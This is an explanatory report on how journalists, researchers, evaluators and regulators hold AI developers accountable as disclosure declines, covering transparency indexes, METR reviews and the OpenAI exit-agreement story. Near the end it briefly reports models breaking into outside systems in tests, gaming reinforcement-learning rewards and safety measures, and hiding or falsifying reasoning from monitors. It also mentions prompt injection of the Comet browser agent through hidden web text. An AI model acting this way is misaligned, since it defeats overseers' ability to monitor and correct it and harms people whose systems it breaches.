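# Who Holds AI Developers Accountable as They Disclose Less? Journalists, Researchers and Regulators

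## What does it mean to hold an AI developer accountable?

Accountability concerns who can make AI developers explain themselves, and what happens when the explanation is poor. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models and are known as frontier developers. They regularly ask customers, investors and governments to believe capability claims, which are statements about what a model can do or how fast models are improving. Anyone can try a released model, but hardly anyone outside the company can try an internal-only model, which the developer uses itself but has not released. The companies also publish less about how they build their systems than they did a few years ago, a decline that researchers track with transparency scores.

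### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" has a loose meaning in politics. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. On his definition, accountability involves two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor must account to the forum for what it has done and defend it. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and a bad judgement may have consequences for the actor. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist.

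Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition. A company can put a three-hundred-page document on its website without anyone having the standing to question the company about it. Openness gives a forum information to work with, so Bovens treats it only as a precondition of accountability.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the threat of a sanction, and some require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens includes the threat because it distinguishes being answerable from merely providing information, but he prefers the milder word "consequences". Ombudsmen in many countries get people redress even though they cannot punish anyone. The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

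The obligation may rest on law, custom, or only the actor's own promise, as with a voluntary audit. Much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies is voluntary. For example, in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, examined non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and any of the four companies could have dropped out partway without a public announcement. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, whose officials answer to voters through a chain of ministers and parliaments. No such chain connects private AI companies to the public, so someone has to create the obligation by law or contract, or do without it.

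Bovens divides the giving of an account into three stages, in which the actor informs, the forum questions and the forum judges. The scholarly chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* has nearly the same three, and quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who puts "establishing facts" first among the things accountability involves. With AI companies, establishing the facts is hard enough to count as a job of its own, and the people who manage it are often not free to tell everyone else. A finer division into five steps therefore helps:

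1. Information comes out.
2. Someone asks a question.
3. Someone checks the answer.
4. Someone publishes the result.
5. Something follows.

### Who takes the steps

Journalists work from documents and from people willing to talk, and they can report a company's answer or its failure to give one. Academic researchers run experiments, mostly on models that the public can use. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the company that test its models or examine its claims. They include METR, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Transluce, which builds tools for examining models. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free access to their models.

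The US and UK governments have their own testing institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that their pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Unlike these institutes, regulators have legal powers over the companies. The main regulator in the European Union is the European Commission's AI Office, while in the United States individual states have passed their own laws. Employees know the most because they work with the internal-only models. Courts can compel evidence and order remedies, but only after somebody brings a case.

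Alone, each of them can manage only some of the steps:

| | Get information out | Ask | Check | Publish | Bring consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | When a source talks | Yes | Partly, from documents and sources | Yes | Bad publicity |
| Academic researchers | From released models | Yes | Released models only | Yes | Bad publicity |
| Third-party evaluators | From released models | Yes | Released models; anything else by invitation | Freely on their own tests, otherwise on agreed terms | Bad publicity |
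| Government testing institutes | From released models | Yes | Released models; anything else mostly by agreement | Within official and company confidentiality | No |
| Regulators | Where a law lets them demand it | Yes | If they have the experts | Within secrecy rules | Fines and orders |
| Employees | Yes, at personal risk | Inside the company | Often | At the same risk | No |
| Courts | Once someone sues | Yes | With expert witnesses | Yes, in judgments | Yes |

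Bad publicity is a real consequence. Bovens cites Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career were ruined by press coverage of nepotism allegations. The rows also overlap in practice. METR, which is partly funded by the UK institute, has a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing whether developers could lose control of their systems, so a regulator may rely on an evaluator for part of its checking.

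### What the companies put out

The most familiar document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and known risks. A risk report is a broader, periodic written argument about how dangerous the developer's models are, often with a full private version and a redacted public one. Like any argument, it can fail to support its conclusion. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report alongside non-public material and, in the original version of its review, judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

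In an audit, an outsider uses non-public information to examine a company's systems or claims against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a model or organisation. An audit needs both, because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" would easily pass verification. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust.

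Longer documents do not necessarily lead to better questions. Sam Wallace works at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, which is a client of the consultant Dunstan Allison-Hope. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out that benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor or a legislator. Drawing on decades in sustainability reporting, they ask for disclosures on a regular schedule and in a standard format, so that readers can compare them across companies and years.

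### How far in an outsider can get

Step three depends on access. The lowest level of access, which everyone has, covers the published documents and the released product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing the product has limits. Safety guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage caps can stop a tester from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. Testing a released product also comes too late to prevent a bad release.

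Evaluators with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. If a company grants this access before release and switches the guardrails off, evaluators can find dangerous abilities in time for someone to act, though they may miss some. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens all of the model's workings and lets evaluators train it further to see what emerges. Charnock and colleagues treat how long evaluators have access as a separate question. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

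Most outside evaluations depend on an invitation from the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, twelve of which came from partnerships with developers. The three done without company involvement all covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

Outsiders need access to a company's records and staff to check claims about the company itself, such as how much faster its research now moves. Prompting its models, however freely, cannot settle such claims. In an October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR worked from existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, close to that of the company's own risk staff.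 Dmytro Sizov reported in the Ukrainian-language *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026) that six researchers had company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, METR has no legal authority behind its access and depends on Anthropic's permission.

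People use "transparency" for both public disclosure, which anyone can read, and private disclosure, which only a regulator or an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues use the word only for public disclosure.

The gap between a developer's public and private accounts can be narrow and still matter. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those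 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A claim that stalls

Suppose a developer called Larkfield announces that its new internal-only model doubles a programmer's output. The only information it releases is one sentence in a system card, which doesn't define "output". Nobody can check the claim without knowing what was counted. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly complains that real companies' statements about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to prove or disprove.

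A reporter asks how Larkfield measured it. The company replies that its programmers each used to complete ten code changes a week and now complete twenty. It declines to share the data, which it has no duty to disclose. An academic cannot repeat the measurement because the model is not for sale. The matter could easily end there, with two steps taken and everyone quoting the figure.

Suppose Larkfield does invite an evaluator in. The evaluator confirms from the logs that weekly changes per programmer have doubled, but also finds that the average change has shrunk from 100 lines of code to 60. Weekly lines per programmer have therefore risen by a fifth, from 1,000 to 1,200. Lines are a poor measure too, so the evaluator asks for a trial that randomly assigns which tasks programmers can use the model for. Larkfield refuses, with a product launch six days away.

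The evaluator writes up the evidence it has. Its contract gives Larkfield a redaction right, the power to remove information before publication, and Larkfield removes the figures on the size of changes because they might show a competitor how its tools work. Readers learn that the evaluator thinks the gain is probably well short of double, but they can't judge whether it is right. An investor who relied on Larkfield's claim might sue, and a regulator might act if some law covers misleading statements about unreleased models. If neither happens, Larkfield gets a week of bad press and repeats the claim at its next launch.

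### The argument over secrecy

Real companies have reasons for refusals like Larkfield's. Anthropic wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot share everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The worry about misuse has substance, since a full description of a safeguard also shows people how to break it. Developers already withhold their detailed scenarios for how a model might contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Even trusted evaluators pose some risk. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and that one who works for several companies can unintentionally pass know-how between them. They think ordinary precautions from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements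 and temporary accounts, can likely address most of these risks.

A further reason for withholding information is peculiar to AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason to anyone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, but a company guarding its lead would also want to withhold those details. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

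The critics' main point is that a developer that chooses what to release is, in the words of Brundage and colleagues, "checking their own homework" while competing on speed and market position. Readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hides something dangerous or something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues propose letting independent experts read the confidential material and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. The public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that this is enough while the science of AI risk is so immature. Cotra argues for evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion so that readers can form their own. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that are legally and socially awkward to share in private.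 Scientists who have much less to gain than company staff from faster AI development could join the debate, and lenient evaluators would be easier to spot. Cotra acknowledges that this ideal is out of reach and that METR did not publish the prompts and code from a recent investigation of its own.

Of the two justifications for secrecy, preventing misuse covers much less than protecting trade secrets. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a fairly small set of facts, such as how to get past a safeguard, but it gives a company no reason to hide how it counted its programmers' output. Trade secrecy can cover almost anything, because nearly every detail of how a developer trains its models or organises its staff is useful to a rival. When disclosure is voluntary, the developer decides where that protection ends.

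## How much less do developers disclose, and where is capability gathering?

### When the details stopped

OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave the model's size, the sources of its training data and the amount of computation used to train it. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld all three from its 98-page report on GPT-4, along with the model's architecture, or internal design. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to reproduce its work quickly. He expected safety to become a reason later, once models had abilities that could easily do great harm.

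Meta and Google were slower to reduce disclosure. Meta's technical report on Llama 2, also from 2023, still set out the categories of harmful behaviour that the company had tried to train out of the model. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers raised the issue because the company had publicly promised to release them.

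### How the index scores a company

Single cases like these can mislead, so researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have scored the industry since October 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. It has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company and its flagship model, and each yes earns a point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions about what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it.

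Companies can earn one point by disclosing what their model cost to build. IBM earned it by reporting that one of its Granite models cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was the only other company to disclose this. Companies earn points for disclosure, not good conduct, and can even earn some of them by admitting that they lack a figure, provided they name the supplier who has it.

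The researchers ask each company for a report that answers all 100 questions. Two researchers score every answer separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. They settle disagreements by discussion and then send the scores to the company, which can contest them or publish more information. That last stage added almost ten points to the average score in 2025.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025, which the researchers often report as 40. A dash in the table means the index did not score the company that year.

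| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

Meta and OpenAI were the two most open of the six companies that the index has scored every year, and they are now the two least open. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. It shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business, though a frontier developer might have more to lose by doing the same. IBM sells to other businesses, which want to know where a model's data came from before they build on it, and a $10 million model involves fewer secrets that a rival would pay for.

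AI companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the models' effects on society. On average, they earned 15% of the available points for disclosing properties of the training data, such as its size and languages. They earned 26% on compute, 25% on usage and 29% on impact. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. Ten of the thirteen companies published none of the key figures on energy, carbon or water.

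The most important gap for checking capability claims is in how companies report test results. Twelve of the thirteen companies publish results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also publish the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions may be remembering the answers, so without the overlap figure a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from memory.

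### How much of the fall is real?

About eleven points of the index's 17-point fall between 2024 and 2025 come from changes in which companies took part. Five developers that averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22. The average for the nine companies present in both years fell six points, from 55 to 49.

The average score fell by only six points because IBM gained 31. The other eight companies' average fell by almost eleven points, from 54 to just under 44. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than before.

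The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% (14 of 19) to 30% (seven of 23) in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company explained that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. For six important companies that sent no report, the researchers searched for public information themselves, with help from an AI agent.

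The six companies that sent no report averaged 25 points, against 54 for the seven that did. Part of that gap comes from the method, because a company writing its own report can release information that no search would find, such as an organisation chart. But Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can meet only with material that is already public, such as open weights or a change log. The reporting companies met 4.6 of these on average and the others 3.5, which suggests that the companies that didn't report were less open to begin with.

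Among the nine companies in both editions, the method changed only for Anthropic and Mistral. Without those two, the average barely changes, from 56 to 54, although five of the remaining seven companies still scored lower. The missing reports matter even if the change in method explains part of the drop, because companies answered questions by filling them in, and a company that stops doing so has become less answerable. Anthropic is a mixed case, since it wrote no report but worked through the researchers' draft with them at length.

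In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators while taking part, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without these disclosures, the 2024 average would have been about 44. The 2024 peak was therefore partly a result of companies taking part in the index, and the score fell when they lost interest in doing so.

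The changed questions are the hardest part to adjust for. Only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged in 2025, while 55 were new and the rest were revised. Some became stricter. A company used to get credit for saying its language model could do "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, for instance by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. The obvious way to measure the net effect would be to score the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions.

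Wan and colleagues answer instead with examples of companies that stopped disclosing specific facts, which changes in the questions cannot explain. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, but a year later it gave no figure. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider and no longer names one. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a particular type, and now gives the type and the total hours but not the number of chips.

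Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is a weaker example. Its flagship was an open-weights model in 2024, meaning that anyone could download it, but a closed one in 2025. That change and the missing report could explain much of the fall. Meta and OpenAI are better evidence of a real decline, since both wrote their own reports in both years, yet Meta still lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. Most large developers probably became less open in 2025, but by much less than 17 points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also records a fall in 2025 after a rise the year before, but this appears to be the same finding rather than a second measurement.

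Companies have at least become more explicit about refusing to disclose information. Anthropic's entry lists the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary, withheld to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledges withholding information on 33 indicators and Google on 30. Google gives specific reasons for some of these. It argues that details of its data could help someone poison that data, and that there is no agreed standard for reporting environmental effects. It also argues that a training compute figure, combined with the model's size and architecture, would let competitors, and perhaps attackers, piece together how the model works.

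What the companies withhold does not depend very closely on how dangerous it would be to disclose, though Google's argument about compute is plausible. Eight of the thirteen, including Google and Anthropic, describe how they protect their models from theft, where secrecy might seem most useful. Wan and colleagues think a company can do this in the detail the index asks for with little or no loss of security.

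### The gaps in AI agents

The transparency index covers models, but people increasingly use agents, which are products that add software to a model so that it can browse, send messages or run programs with little supervision. Much of an agent's behaviour depends on that software, so a safety test of the model alone can miss that behaviour. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and filled in 45 fields for each.

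When the index came out in February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported that 198 of the 1,350 fields had no public information. The updated paper puts the number at 227. Most of the gaps are in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) are empty, compared with about 8% of the other 1,110 fields.

Thirteen of the 30 agents work at what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy. At the highest of these levels, the user mostly watches. Developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the thirteen: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents.

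All four of those agents come from frontier developers. Claude Code was the only one of the 30 with an entry in all eight safety fields, while the general-purpose agent Manus and the agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI each had an entry in one. So the companies that disclose the least about how they make their models are also the most open about testing them. In the transparency index, OpenAI and Anthropic likewise each scored zero for disclosure about compute and 80% for disclosure about the measures they take to reduce a model's risks.

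Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent. Once a user gives the agent a task, it works by itself, and the user cannot easily step in until it finishes. Security researchers showed in 2025 that attackers could command the agent through text hidden in a web page. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet.

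The agent index is based only on public information, without any testing, so an empty field may mean that a company did the work but didn't disclose it. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. The researchers also rewrote most of the fields and the entry criteria after the 2024 edition, so we can't use their figures to tell whether the disclosure gap is growing.

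### What companies publish more of

Some kinds of disclosure have grown. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to judge how well 13 organisations document what happens after they release a model. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Anthropic, for example, has published studies of the economic tasks people give its model Claude and an analysis of a million consumer conversations.

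Partnership on AI assessed four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on AI's effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. It judged that the leading organisations had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three. Other organisations often lagged. The public still does not know how common harms or serious incidents are. Developers do report child sexual abuse material, but outsiders do not know how often people misuse the models in other ways.

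Companies also publish accounts of problems they have found. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026, which covers misuse the company says it disrupted. The cases include a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, and work on weapons guidance software in Yemen. Such reports are far more specific than a general statement about risk, but they contain only what the company detected and chose to describe, so nobody can use them to estimate how much misuse it missed.

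Developers also made uncomfortable disclosures in the same months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Cotra notes that after a run of such incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Cotra also warns about the safety scores companies publish, because it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those particular tests.

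Stock-market rules have added another channel for disclosure. Anthropic said in the amended prospectus for its share sale in November 2026 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That statement carries more weight in a prospectus than in a blog post because investors can sue if a prospectus is false.

Developers now tell the public more about who uses a model, how they tested it and what went wrong, but less about how they made it. The index's scores by subject fit this pattern, though the questions changed. On compute, companies earned 51% of the points in 2024 and 26% in 2025. On impact, they rose from 15% to 29%, which is still low.

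The recipients of disclosures are also changing. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies disclose information privately, to governments or to one another. Where private disclosure is voluntary, a company can stop. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

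### Two kinds of consolidation

People who say AI capability is consolidating can mean that a few companies hold most of the computing power and the best models, or that companies keep their best models to themselves. Either can happen without the other, since a few companies could dominate the market and still sell everything they build, and many companies could each hide their strongest system.

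The agent index gives a sense of the first kind of concentration. Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of the 30 agents, and Chinese companies make five. Outside China, almost all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A business that builds an agent on one of these models usually cannot inspect it, so it could not tell customers how the model was made. Leon Staufer, who led the index, points out that a price rise, an outage or a lapse in safety in one model could spread to hundreds of agents. The concentration also makes an evaluator's job easier, because a few models account for so much of the market.

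Computing power follows a similar pattern. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI have all disclosed, either publicly or for the transparency index, that they train on their own chips. AI21 Labs and Writer rent theirs from cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, which also compete with them. Stanford HAI reported in December 2025 that seven established AI companies made up more than 35% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Stock prices are only a rough guide to who holds the chips, but they indicate who can afford to buy more.

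The companies do not disclose enough to allow a better measure. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) found no leading model whose developer had directly reported its training compute. Outside estimates come from the research group Epoch AI and can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30. Half of the models in Ritchie's data have no estimate, including nearly every leading model of the past year.

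Ritchie wants the figure because it bears on how fast AI will improve. If progress comes mainly from more compute, chip factories, data centres and power grids limit its speed. If it comes mainly from better methods, those limits matter much less. Companies already know their numbers because they need them for reports to regulators, and Ritchie argues that they could publish them the same day. A reader commented under the article that companies count calculations in different ways, so the figures might not be comparable. That is a fair objection to ranking companies by compute, but figures with a note on the counting method would still be more useful than an estimate that may be off by a factor of 30.

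Ritchie contrasts this silence with what the companies' leaders say. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay the same month that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

Outsiders know even less about models that companies never release. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees fear these are unsafe to release. Withholding such a model may be the responsible choice, and it also keeps the model from people who would misuse it. But a company can use an unreleased model to write code and speed up its research, pulling further ahead of its rivals while its public products stay the same.

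A developer that stopped releasing its best models could keep the same scores on both indexes, because the transparency index scores a flagship that the company has released and the agent index excludes products that a company uses only internally. System cards come out only with a release, and the public sees risk reports only in redacted form. Otherwise, the public learns about unreleased models from leaks, from evaluators such as METR when a company gives them access, and from whatever the company decides to post, such as the figures OpenAI released in November 2026 on how well its base models predict unseen text.

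## What can journalists find out when companies say less?

Reporters have no legal right to enter an AI company or read its records. They depend on briefings, company filings, current and former employees, leaked documents and court records. The company has almost complete control over briefings but hardly any over court records.

### The company's own words

Before launching a model, a developer may let chosen reporters try it or talk to staff, usually under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Until then, reporters can run their own tests and, if the terms let them share anything, consult outside experts. They can find out whether the product works as the company demonstrated, but not how the company trained it or how far it lags behind internal-only models, because the company doesn't give them training details or access to those models.

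Answers on the record also commit the company to a position that a reporter can later compare with other evidence. Sometimes they contain an admission, as when Sutskever said in 2023 that OpenAI was withholding details mainly because of competition.

Companies also write their own securities filings, but the law sets what these must contain. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it now has to file quarterly and annual reports like other listed American companies. Reporters can use them to learn about its revenue, spending, lawsuits and the risks it thinks investors should know about. An outside accounting firm audits the financial statements. No one audits statements about what a model can do, although the threat of a lawsuit gives the company's lawyers a reason to read them closely.

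When a company is not listed, journalists can use a business partner's public filings to estimate its finances without its help. In October 2025 Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income for the quarter by $3.1 billion. Dividing that by Microsoft's stake of about 27% suggests that OpenAI lost roughly $11.5 billion in three months. The estimate is imprecise because the stake was changing at the time.

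### One story from question to consequence

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, looked into why people who left OpenAI said so little about it. The two leaders of its superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems much smarter than people, had just announced they were leaving. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on 17 May, Piper (2024) reported that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising it. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage Willison (2024) quoted the same day. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

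Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

By then former employees were giving Vox documents, eventually hundreds of pages, and on 22 May Piper published a second story that compared them with the apology. Under a separation letter signed by Kwon, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman in three places, gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back or to stop people from selling it.

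The documents also showed how OpenAI put pressure on people. In two cases it gave departing employees seven days to sign, and when one asked for another week, a representative repeated the deadline. After another former employee refused to sign and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned that he would be shut out of tender offers, which private companies occasionally arrange so that staff can sell their shares. OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had not taken back anyone's equity.

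Besides reviewing the documents, Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law whether such terms were normal. One called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". She also asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into papers that Altman signed, and Vox reported that the company did not answer directly.

Altman and other executives took questions from staff about the contract on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers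 From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees. Outsiders could not easily count the rest, because anyone still bound by the agreement could not safely say so.

OpenAI did not promise that every former employee could sell shares regardless of what they said in public, which left one of Piper's points unresolved. The documents showed what the terms were and who had signed them, but they did not prove that Altman's apology was false, because an executive can sign a paper without reading it. The clause had been there for five years, and OpenAI dropped it within a week of the first story, though it might have done so without the press, since Kwon's team had already noticed the clause.

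In June a group of OpenAI insiders took their complaints to the New York Times. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes one of them, former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, accusing the company of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI. That accusation is much harder to check than the exit agreements were. To report on the agreements, Piper didn't need access to a model or knowledge of how one works, and readers could look at the contracts themselves.

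### What insiders told the press in 2026

By autumn 2026 some employees were criticising their companies under their own names. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that several colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns.

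Curi examined how much influence such people have over their employers. Executives cannot easily ignore the best researchers because they are scarce. After the previous year's bidding wars, a few had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Greg Brockman, its president, had also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

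An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different account of the cause, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Both accounts could be partly true, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much each explains. Employees have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and the company has a reason to play it down. Curi's sources close to the companies also pointed to a third cause, that executives now expect some regulation and want to shape it.

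OpenAI's tolerance had limits. The day before Curi's article appeared, it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Later that month, two recently fired OpenAI safety researchers gave their side on a new podcast, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026).

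In November, Axios published a more alarming report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen unnamed people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

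Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that more capable models get better at cheating in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. This cheating can include getting around safety measures. The second is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide the reasoning they write before answering, or write a misleading version of it. Researchers monitor this reasoning for signs of trouble.

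OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. In the replies Mills printed, neither company denied that the debate was taking place.

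### What anonymous sources can establish

A reporter who grants anonymity normally knows the source's name and job and can ask how the person learned something, but readers get only a description. Mills's phrase "familiar with the internal debates" could describe either a scientist who ran the tests or a friend who only heard about them.

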